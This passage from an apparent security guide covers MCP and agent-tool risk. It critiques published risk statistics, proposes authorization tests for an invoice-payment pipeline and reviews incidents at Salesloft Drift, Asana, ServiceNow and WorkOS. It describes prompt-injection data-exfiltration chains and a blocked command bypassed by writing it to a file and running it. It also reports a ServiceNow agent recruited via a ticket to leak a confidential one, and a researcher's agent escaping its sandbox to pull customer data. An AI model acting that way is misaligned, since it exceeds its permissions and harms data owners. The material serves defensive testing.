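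In *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs*, Yosef checked 281 popular MCP setups for two traits. Pynt reported that 72% exposed a sensitive capability, such as file operations or cloud services, and 13% accepted input from untrusted sources. Pynt classified the 9% with both traits as high-risk.

Going from single servers to groups of servers needs a formula, and Pynt's public summaries don't give one. The full report is behind a request form. *MCP Poses Security Risks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also noted that Yosef hadn't disclosed the method. But the published rates are enough to test the results:

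| Number of servers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pynt's published figures | 9% | 36% | 52% | 71% | 92% |
| Independent flaws, with p = 9% | 9% | 17% | 25% | 38% | 61% |
| At least one server with untrusted input, at 13% each | 13% | 24% | 34% | 50% | 75% |
| An input and an action, if the 9% is part of the 13% and the 72% | 9% | 22% | 33% | 50% | 75% |
| An input and an action, if the 9% is separate from both | 9% | 36% | 52% | 71% | 92% |

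Independent flaws can't explain Pynt's published figures, since Pynt was writing about combinations. But every dangerous combination needs at least one server that accepts untrusted input. If 13% of servers accept it and someone picks servers at random, only 34% of groups of three and 75% of groups of ten contain such a server. Pynt's figures exceed this upper limit for every group of two or more.

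The bottom row suggests what happened. Suppose the three percentages describe separate groups: 9% of servers have both traits, 13% have only untrusted input, 72% have only a sensitive action, and the remaining 6% have neither. Then 78% of servers have no untrusted input and 19% have no sensitive action. The chance that a random group of n servers contains both traits is:

P = 1 − 0.78ⁿ − 0.19ⁿ + 0.06ⁿ

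The formula subtracts the groups with no untrusted input and the groups with no sensitive action, then adds back the groups with neither, because it subtracted those twice. It reproduces all five published figures. Pynt hasn't confirmed using this formula, but a match this close is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Either Pynt described its rates badly, or the calculation wrongly treated overlapping categories of servers as separate. In the first case, 22% of the servers accept untrusted input, 81% expose a sensitive action, and the growth figures are right for randomly chosen servers. In the second, the rates mean what they appear to mean, and the correct figures are about 33% for three servers and 75% for ten. The second explanation fits better with the press release, which says 9% of servers "combined both above traits".

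Pynt's figures describe how often a random group of servers contains two ingredients of an attack. They don't include the chance that anyone attacks or that the model follows the attacker's instructions. VentureBeat nevertheless reported that ten plugins create "a 92% probability of exploitation" and that the threat "compounds exponentially". Pynt invited this reading by calling the figures an exploitation risk. But its figures don't grow exponentially, and rise by only 21 percentage points between five servers and ten.

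People also choose servers for the job they need done, not at random. An assistant that pays invoices from a mailbox needs both an untrusted input and a sensitive action. Pynt's measure would put it at 100% with just those two connections, however well the employer and the bank checked each payment.

Pynt sells a product that looks for risky combinations of tools, so it benefits from alarming numbers. Its general point is still right, and its advice to enable only the servers in use and isolate the powerful ones is sound. It also recommends asking the user to confirm every server call, which conflicts with Bhatia and Neuman's warning about asking too often.

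### Flaws, working combinations and attacks

Academic surveys give other percentages, which range from 7.6% to 86% mostly because the researchers counted different things. A flaw is a mistake in a server's code or settings. An exploitable combination is a sequence of tool calls that someone has gotten to work. An attack occurs when someone uses such a sequence against a victim.

*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) explains why a dangerous path through a skill's code doesn't automatically lead to an attack. Skills are packages of instructions and code that an agent can load. In ordinary software, an attacker may be able to type directly into a vulnerable program. With a skill, the attacker controls only some of the text that the agent reads, and the agent writes the command, so the dangerous path is harmless unless some text leads the agent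 to write a dangerous command. An attack can also work when the skill has no flaw, because a malicious command can run in the agent's own command line before the skill starts.

The highest percentage comes from counting flaws. Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-in-SoS*, scanned the code of 222 popular MCP servers written in Python and found at least one recognised type of weakness in 191 of them (86%). Of the 15,962 findings, 30.4% were for missing authorization and 15.3% for missing authentication, which fits the identity gaps in the invoice chain. But authorization is optional in MCP, and a server that runs only on its user's own machine may not need a login, so some of these findings may matter little in practice.

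Kumar and colleagues also argue that weaknesses rarely occur alone. Of the repositories with a weakness in their tools, 87% also have one in the protocol layer, which includes logins and permissions. If weaknesses cluster like this, the formula that assumes independent flaws is wrong. That 87% is weaker evidence of clustering than it looks, though, because missing authorization alone affects 154 of the 222 repositories, so a repository chosen at random would have at least a 69% chance of a protocol weakness.

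*Same Name, Different Server* found far fewer problems. About 15% of its servers had at least one finding and 11% had a serious one, though correcting for false alarms lowers the estimate for serious problems to roughly 7.6%. A reviewer could therefore justify almost any value of p between 7.6% and 86%, depending on what counts as a flaw.

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, looked for tools that could be used to steal data. They collected 12,230 tools from 1,360 servers and had a language model read each tool's description, with three people checking its answers. They classed 5,666 tools as potentially risky, but when they ran the tools, only 1,062 brought in outside text, read private data or sent data out in the way such theft requires. Those tools were on 370 servers, or 27.2% of the total.

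That 27.2% is the share of servers with at least one ingredient, and only two servers had all three. Based on Zhao and colleagues' counts, a random group of three servers would together have all three ingredients about 1% of the time, and a random group of ten about 21% of the time. These numbers are much lower than Pynt's because data theft needs three ingredients instead of two, and because a tool counted only if it worked in the test. They may be too low, since about 30% of the servers needed hard-to-get accounts with outside services.

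The team then built ten attack chains from popular tools and ran each one ten times, with the application set to act without asking the user. The paper's summary reports that nine chains leaked data at least once, but only 36 of the 100 runs succeeded. One chain failed every time, apparently because its tools were so unrelated that the model didn't use them together. The chain most relevant to the invoice used a single Microsoft 365 server that could read, list and send email. It succeeded in three of its ten runs, so a mailbox server can be dangerous on its own.

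The choice of model made a large difference. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attempt on a common chain of three tools, while DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in most tests. All four are 2025 models, so the exact rates are out of date, but a formula based only on the number of servers can't account for such large differences between models.

In a larger scan, described in *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,121 servers and produced 27,123 reports of possible attacks. A language model writes each report, giving the attack's steps and predicted effect. The researchers call a report confirmed only when a person carries out the steps on an isolated machine and sees that effect. They tested the 150 reports from a sample of 100 servers and confirmed 124, leaving about 27,000 unconfirmed.

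Applying the sample's 83% success rate to the whole collection would give more than 22,000 real problems, but the sample doesn't represent the collection well. Servers with at least 50 tools produced 31% of the reports about combinations, but none of the ones in the sample. Some of the reports also overlap. On the other hand, the scanner misses some real problems. With its filters off, it found another 44 on the same 100 servers, along with several hundred more reports that the researchers couldn't confirm.

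This scan provides the clearest evidence that combinations of tools matter. In one case, a tool blocked dangerous commands such as deleting files, but another tool on the same server could write files. An attacker could write the forbidden command into a file and then have the first tool run it. Zha and colleagues confirmed 19 combinations of this general kind, on nine of the 100 servers. None of the 19 worked when they used only the last tool in the sequence. The scan covered one server at a time, so it couldn't find paths between servers, such as from a mailbox on one to a payment tool on another.

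None of these surveys measures how often attacks happen. VentureBeat describes a real attack that Koi Security discovered. Someone added a single line of code to postmark-mcp, a package for sending email, and from version 1.0.16 it secretly copied every outgoing message to the attacker. The attack didn't depend on combining servers or tricking a model. A company's chance of a similar attack depends on who publishes its software and how carefully the company checks updates, and none of the three formulas includes either factor.

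### The invoice pipeline before and after

Suppose the employer's assistant has four connections:

| Connection | Admits untrusted text? | Can do damage? |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox server | Yes, emails from anyone | Yes, it can send mail |
| Web browser server | Yes, any web page | Yes, it can submit forms |
| File store | No, only staff can write to it | Yes, it can share and delete files |
| Finance agent | No, if the finance company is honest | Yes, it can pay |

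Two connections admit untrusted text and four can do damage, so there are 2 × 4 = 8 dangerous paths. The employer doesn't need the browser to pay invoices, and removing it leaves 1 × 3 = 3 paths. Removing the file store instead would leave 2 × 3 = 6. The browser is the better one to drop because it both admits untrusted text and can do damage.

Next, the employer adds a check outside the model that compares the account number in every payment with the supplier records. This check can catch a forged account number that the employee has approved, which the seven consistency checks can't.

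The estimate for payments assumes that an attacker plants one forged set of bank details in an email and another on a web page. It also assumes that each has a 10% chance of causing a wrong payment, and that the new check misses 12% of those, as the guard in *MCPHunt* did. The 10% is a guess, and the 12% comes from a different kind of check, so comparing rows is more useful than looking at any single number.

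| Setup | Dangerous paths | Chance of a wrong payment |
|---|---|---|
| As built | 8 | 1 − 0.9² = 19% |
| Browser removed | 3 | 10% |
| Browser kept, account check added | 8, with 2 of them checked | 1 − 0.988² = 2.4% |
| Browser removed, account check added | 3, with 1 of them checked | 0.10 × 0.12 = 1.2% |
| The same, but the assistant can edit the supplier records | 3, with 1 of them poorly checked | 0.10 × 0.50 = 5% |

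For payments alone, the check reduces risk much more than removing the browser does. The 19% may even be too high an estimate of what the browser adds, because the same model reads both sources and would probably be fooled by both forgeries or neither. But the check protects only payments. With the browser still connected, a hostile web page could cause the assistant to send emails or delete files without triggering the account check. The employer should add the check and remove the browser, starting with the check if the main worry is losing money.

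The last row shows the risk when the attack can also affect the check. If the assistant can update supplier records from emails, an earlier forged message may already have changed the account number that the check relies on. If the check then misses half of the wrong payments, as assumed here, the risk is about four times as high as with protected records. Giving the assistant read-only access to the records would prevent this and cost much less than adding another check.

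These are chances per attack, not per year. With the browser removed, if the mailbox receives 20 forged invoices a year, each for €4,200, the expected yearly loss is 20 × 10% × €4,200 = €8,400 without the check and about €1,000 with it. The employer could replace the guessed 10% with a measured rate by sending forged invoices to a test copy of the assistant. This would take many attempts, because even if none of 50 independent attempts caused a wrong payment, the true rate could be as high as about 6%.

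## Testing the pipeline and diagnosing failures from real incidents

Sending forged invoices to a test copy of the assistant measures how often they fool its language model. The software checks around the model need a different test, in which a reviewer sends a request the checks should reject and sees whether they do.

### Eight requests that should fail

The reviewer needs a test copy of the pipeline, two employees with different approval limits, two customer accounts at the finance company, and a bank test account with no real money in it. The reviewer first checks that the ordinary €4,200 payment succeeds. If it doesn't, a later refusal may only mean that the test copy is broken. Each later test changes one thing.

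It's best to send most of these requests straight to the server rather than through the assistant. If the assistant's model declines to make a bad request, the reviewer doesn't learn how the server would have handled it. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a guide from a company that makes security testing software, points out that an MCP server is a web API and accepts requests from any client that can send them. For example, a server may hide a tool from some users but still run it if they call it by name.

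Web services usually return error 401 if they don't accept a credential, and 403 if they accept it but it doesn't permit the action.

| Test | What the reviewer sends | Expected refusal | What a wrong acceptance means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong user | A request for the €4,200 payment from an employee who may approve only €1,000 | 403, and no order reaches the bank | The service checks the agent's permissions but not the employee's |
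| Wrong audience | The mailbox token, sent to the finance agent | 401 | The service checks who signed a token but not whom it was for, so a thief at one service can use its tokens at others |
| Expired token | A genuine token, ten minutes after it ran out | 401 | A leaked token may work forever |
| Replayed token | A copy of a valid token, sent from another machine without its private key; then a completed payment order, sent a second time | 401 for the copy; no second payment for the repeated order | Anyone who copies a token can use it, or one approval can pay twice |
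| Widened scope | A request to exchange the read-mail token for one that can pay | The authorization server refuses, or issues a token that can still only read mail | Authority can grow at a hop |
| Another user's handle | The first customer's payment draft, requested with the second customer's own valid login | "Not found", exactly as for a made-up handle | The server treats possession of a handle as ownership |
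| Altered arguments | An approved payment of €4,200, submitted as €4,300 and then with a different account number | The tool refuses and asks for a new approval | The system stores "approved" without recording what the person approved |
| Revocation during a task | A payment paused just before it reaches the bank, then resumed after the employee cancels | The next step fails and no money moves | Later tokens outlive the permission they came from, or nobody checks for cancellation before paying |

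The ten-minute wait in the third test allows for clocks that disagree slightly. In the fourth test, a copied token will work if the system uses plain bearer tokens. The reviewer should still record this as a weakness and note how long the copy kept working. The last test needs a time limit agreed in advance, because a cancellation can take a while to reach another company.

Before passing a test, the reviewer should check the bank's test account as well as the error message, because a tool can return an error after making the payment.

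If software outside the model decides whether to allow a request, the same request should get the same answer every time. If a request fails and later succeeds with nothing changed, that strongly suggests a language model is making the decision.

Three of the attacks that Dantuluri and Sundi tried on their broker are worth adding to the list. In the first, they used a token with a restriction that the broker couldn't read. A service should refuse such a token, because skipping unreadable restrictions gives an attacker an easy way to remove them. In the second, an agent tried to delegate a token that belonged to a different agent. In the third, they used a token whose parent had been revoked, which is a quick version of the revocation test.

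The employer can run all of these tests on the assistant and the mailbox server, but it needs permission to run them on the finance company's or the bank's systems. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by how much governance the agents share. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations work under agreed rules. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. The invoice chain belongs in the second tier, so the employer should ask for a test environment in its contract with the finance company, and for the results of any tests it can't run itself.

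Teams also need to repeat the tests after changing the framework, tool server or authorization settings. A new payment function, for example, may lack the ownership check that the old one had.

### What one log record has to hold

When a test fails, or a supplier phones about a missing payment, somebody has to work out what happened. Many systems would record the €4,200 payment like this:

`10:04:12 finance-agent create_payment SUCCESS`

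That may all be true, but an investigator can't learn from it who asked for the payment, how much was sent, which account received it, or whether anyone approved it. If the finance agent made forty payments that morning, the investigator can't even tell which one it refers to.

A good record for the same payment, written by the finance company's policy enforcement point, would look more like this:

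| Field | Entry | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Original principal | Employee 4471 at the employer | The subject of the verified token |
| Acting agent | The finance agent, running copy 12 | Its workload certificate |
| Delegation chain | Employee, then assistant, then finance agent, with the ID of each token | The verified tokens |
| Task | Payment task 88213, for invoice 2071 | The finance company's task store |
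| Policy decision | Allowed at 10:04:11 under version 14 of the payment rule, using approval 553 | The enforcement point |
| Exact arguments | €4,200.00, the full account number, invoice 2071 | The order as it went to the bank |
| Result | Accepted, with the bank's payment reference | The bank's reply |

The third column matters as much as the second. The log can include a name that the assistant typed into a message, or an explanation that a model wrote, but only with a label such as "reported by the assistant". An explanation such as "Paid the supplier as the employee approved" can help locate the right record, but it is not proof that the employee approved the payment.

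The approval needs its own record of who gave it, when they gave it, and the amount and account they saw. An investigator can then compare approval 553 with the payment order. If the account numbers differ, the number changed after the employee approved the payment. If they match but the number is wrong, the forgery happened before the approval, and the investigator should check where the assistant got the number.

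Records of refusals should be just as detailed. They may be the only sign that somebody has stolen a token and is trying it out.

No log record should contain the token itself, since its ID or a hash is enough to find every action that used it. The full account number is also sensitive, but investigators need it, so it should stay in the record with strict limits on who can read it. The log has to be stored where neither the agents nor anyone using their credentials can delete records.

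With three companies involved, no single log will hold everything. A shared task number lets the companies match their records, but each should also keep its own evidence in case another's log is missing or wrong.

### Stolen tokens at Salesloft Drift

Drift is Salesloft's AI chat agent, which companies put on their websites to answer visitors. These companies could connect Drift to other software, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records and support tickets. In August 2025, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from a very large number of Salesloft's customers.

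According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the Google-owned security firm Mandiant found that the attackers got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, between March and June. The attackers then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens for its customers' connections. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) date the thefts from Salesforce to roughly 8 to 18 August. They later found that the attackers had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

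The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account of its own case. The attackers first logged in to its Salesforce system on 12 August. They counted the records, studied how its support cases worked and looked up the request limits. On 17 August they copied the text of the support cases in just over three minutes. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August, but Cloudflare learned of the problem only when they notified it on 23 August, six days after the theft.

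The affected Salesforce systems accepted the token from anyone who held it, without checking that the caller was Drift. The replayed-token test is meant to detect this missing check.

Okta, an identity software company, was also a Drift customer, and the attackers tried to use its token. The attempts failed because Okta had set its Salesforce system to accept that connection only from Drift's known network addresses. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* calls this the single most important control that prevented a breach. Okta has an interest in telling this story because it sells products to prevent such attacks, but its logs also showed the refused attempts, which matched the signs of attack that Google had published.

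Few companies had done the same. CyberScoop reported that setting these restrictions is manual, often laborious, and requires help from every vendor in the chain. But much of that help was already available in this case. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) notes that Drift had declared its address ranges before the attack and that Salesforce could restrict connections by address.

If the attackers had sent their requests from inside Drift's own cloud environment, though, an address list might have let them through. Okta also recommends mutual TLS and DPoP, which can tie a token to a private key. These would have helped only if Drift had kept its private keys somewhere safer than the tokens, because the attackers were already in the environment where they found the tokens. The finance company's connection to the bank should have both an address list and a token tied to a key, since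 they fail in different circumstances.

The theft was worse because a website chatbot's credential had excess scope. It could read the text of Cloudflare's support cases, where some customers had pasted passwords and keys. Cloudflare searched the stolen text, found 104 of its own API tokens, and replaced them all. It saw no suspicious use of them. According to Larsen and colleagues, the attackers mainly wanted credentials like these, which could get them into other systems.

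The attackers also tried to hide the theft. Cloudflare's timeline shows that they deleted the export job 24 seconds after it finished. Cloudflare was able to reconstruct their actions from other logs only because the stolen credential hadn't let them erase everything.

Salesloft took Drift offline for eleven days in September, replaced its credentials, improved its logging and reduced privileges. Cloudflare disconnected every outside service from Salesforce, reconnected them with new secrets, and began replacing those secrets every week. Weekly replacement is good practice, but it might not have prevented this theft, because the attackers took only five days from their first login to the final copy. Restricting where the token could be used would have stopped them at the start.

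The same kind of attack happened again within months. In October 2025, attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, another company whose software connects to Salesforce, and Okta's figures suggest they gained access to more than 200 organisations' tokens. Attackers now also want credentials for AI services. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reports that a breach at OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, may have exposed the AI provider keys of 1.4% of its users. Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, describes hackers collecting such credentials to run AI models at the credential owners' expense.

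### Other companies' data at Asana

Asana, which makes project management software, launched an MCP server on 1 May 2025 so that customers could reach their projects from AI assistants. On 4 June, it found a bug that could have let the server's users see information from other companies' accounts without having to steal anything.

Asana took the server down, fixed the code, and on 16 June notified every customer with a user who had used the server. UpGuard (2025), a security company, quotes the notice. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* put the number of affected customers at roughly 1,000. There was no sign that an attacker had used the bug or that anyone had looked at another company's data. Still, Asana asked customers to check what they had accessed through the server and delete anything that wasn't theirs, so it evidently couldn't rule out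 that some had seen other companies' data.

Asana's notice gave no technical cause, so any diagnosis is a guess. The exposure was limited to the kinds of objects each user had permission to see, such as projects and tasks. That would fit a server that checked which types of object a user could read but not which company each object belonged to. A cache that returned one customer's results to another could produce the same symptom.

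The test with another user's handle would have had a good chance of catching either fault if the tester used accounts at two different companies, but could easily have missed it with two accounts at the same company. For the finance agent, the tester would log in as one customer and request another customer's payment drafts right after that other customer had viewed them, in case a shared cache exposes them.

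Besides fixing the bug, Asana reset every connection to the server and made users reconnect by hand, according to SANS's *NewsBites*, a newsletter from a security training organisation. This was inconvenient but sensible, because an old connection might still have had the wrong data attached to it.

Asana also offered customers logs of their users' activity on the server. Such logs can show how many people saw the wrong data, but only if each entry includes both the caller's company and the company that owns the record. The operator can then find the affected customers by searching for entries where the two differ. If the entries leave out the record's owner, the operator has to notify everyone who might have been affected.

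### An email address as proof of identity at ServiceNow

ServiceNow's software runs help desks and other internal services for large organisations. Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, found that an outsider could impersonate any ServiceNow user whose email address they knew.

The flaw was in how ServiceNow let outside chatbots and agents send it messages. A program first presented a secret, then gave the email address of the person it was acting for. But ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer, so ServiceNow couldn't use it to tell a company's chatbot from an attacker's program. ServiceNow also accepted the email address without asking the person to log in or confirm anything.

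AppOmni considered these two mistakes a fairly small risk by themselves, since an impostor could do little more than send a misleading message to support staff. They became dangerous because ServiceNow also supplied its customers with an AI agent that could create records almost anywhere in the system. In AppOmni's demonstration, the impostor posed as an administrator and had the agent create a new administrator account.

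The agent asked for confirmation before each change. The impostor couldn't see the question but could answer it by sending another message as the administrator. The approval step added no protection because it relied on the same false identity as the request. In the invoice example, asking "the employee" to confirm in the same chat has the same problem if somebody is impersonating them.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and within a week ServiceNow fixed the systems it hosts by replacing the shared secret and removing the powerful agent. Customers who run the software themselves had to install an update. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. The entry also includes a 14 January 2026 assessment from the US cybersecurity agency that lists no known exploitation. Many organisations were probably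 exposed, as AppOmni found the affected applications at nearly half of its Fortune 100 customers.

AppOmni calls this the most severe AI-driven vulnerability discovered so far. The possible damage may justify "most severe", but "AI-driven" is slightly odd because nobody had to trick a language model. The missing check was an ordinary login, and the wrong-user test would have found the problem. AppOmni's mostly ordinary advice is to require a second form of authentication when linking an outside account to a user, review agents before putting them into use, and switch off the ones nobody needs. It also warns that customers may have built their own agents with the same weakness, which ServiceNow's fix wouldn't correct.

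An earlier finding by Costello did depend on fooling the model. In November 2025, AppOmni described a test run with ServiceNow's prompt injection protection enabled. A user with few permissions wrote instructions into a help-desk ticket. When an administrator asked an agent to categorise the ticket, the agent recruited a more powerful agent, which copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the original one, where the first user could read them.

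Both agents ran with the permissions of the administrator who had started the task, so a permission check would have passed. The system did not check where the instruction came from.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were behaving as intended and updated its documentation. AppOmni reported no victims, and the problem depended on settings that customers can change. But some of the risky settings were defaults, which put agents deployed in the same place on one team and let them find one another. Because ServiceNow left the behaviour unchanged, customers have to fix this themselves by putting powerful agents in separate teams and requiring confirmation for sensitive actions. Confirmation helps because the request goes to the real administrator, who can see that categorising a ticket shouldn't involve copying another one.

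AppOmni sells a product that monitors ServiceNow agents, so it benefits from attention to both findings. Independent evidence is stronger for the impersonation flaw, because ServiceNow publicly acknowledged it and fixed it.

### A stray agent at WorkOS

WorkOS sells login and access software, including authentication for MCP servers. Its *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) reports that a security researcher's agent escaped its testing environment and accessed one of the company's internal tools without authorisation.

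Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) reports that a researcher was running security benchmarks with ARTEX, an AI framework for finding ways into computer systems. The agent first reached a tool that WorkOS's sales staff used on 25 October, and it retrieved customer records in bulk five days later. WorkOS noticed an unusually high number of queries to its customer database, traced them to the tool, and removed public access to it.

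That first repair suggests that people outside the company could reach an internal tool, which could query the customer database with its own access. The queries came from a recognized program, so the database had no obvious reason to reject them. This looks like another confused deputy problem, although WorkOS lists four separate security gaps, and a single check might not have closed them all.

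WorkOS learned whose agent it was because the researcher came forward, so the account of an accidental escape depends partly on the researcher's word. Whether the escape was accidental makes little difference to the repair, because a tool has to refuse unknown callers whether they are thieves or escaped experiments.

The way WorkOS noticed the intrusion wouldn't work well for payments. A bulk download stands out because it involves so many queries, but one payment of €4,200 to the wrong account looks just like the other payments that day. A payment company would need to detect something more like the first access on 25 October, five days before the bulk download, so it needs alerts on unfamiliar callers, new account numbers and refused requests, as well as on volume.

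### From symptom to first repair

Different failures can look alike at first. If the log shows that the employee requested a payment but the employee denies it, an attacker may have impersonated the employee's assistant, replayed a genuine token, or persuaded the finance agent that an approval existed. The acting agent's key and network address help identify an impostor, and the same token ID in two places suggests replay. If the key, address, and token ID all look normal, the investigator should compare the approval record with the exact arguments of the payment.

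In any of these cases, the company should first save the logs and revoke the credential or disable the function that is causing harm. Finding the original cause can take much longer, as it did at Salesloft, where the attackers had been in the company's systems since March.

| Failure | Symptom | Likely missing check | First repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost principal | The log names a service account, and nobody can tell which employee asked | The receiver doesn't require a verified user identity | Refuse payments without one, then pass the identity on through token exchange |
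| Impersonated agent | A familiar agent's name appears with an unfamiliar key or network address | The receiver accepts a name, an email address or a shared secret as proof of identity | Cancel the shared secret and give each agent its own key |
| Replayed credential | One token appears in two places, or one order produces two payments | Nothing ties the token to its holder, or the approval to a single use | Revoke the token and every token derived from it, then require proof of a key |
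| Excess scope | A genuine agent reads or changes something its task didn't involve | The service checks that the agent may use a tool, but not what this task needs | Remove the unneeded permission and issue a narrower token for each task |
| Foreign session state | A customer sees another company's records, or a conversation contains a stranger's messages | The server doesn't check who owns a handle or conversation | Take the function offline, then look up every record by its verified owner as well as its handle |
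| False claim of approval | The system shows "approved", but the person denies it or approved different details | Nothing ties the approval to an authenticated person and the exact arguments | Stop acting on stored approvals and ask again through a channel the agents don't control |
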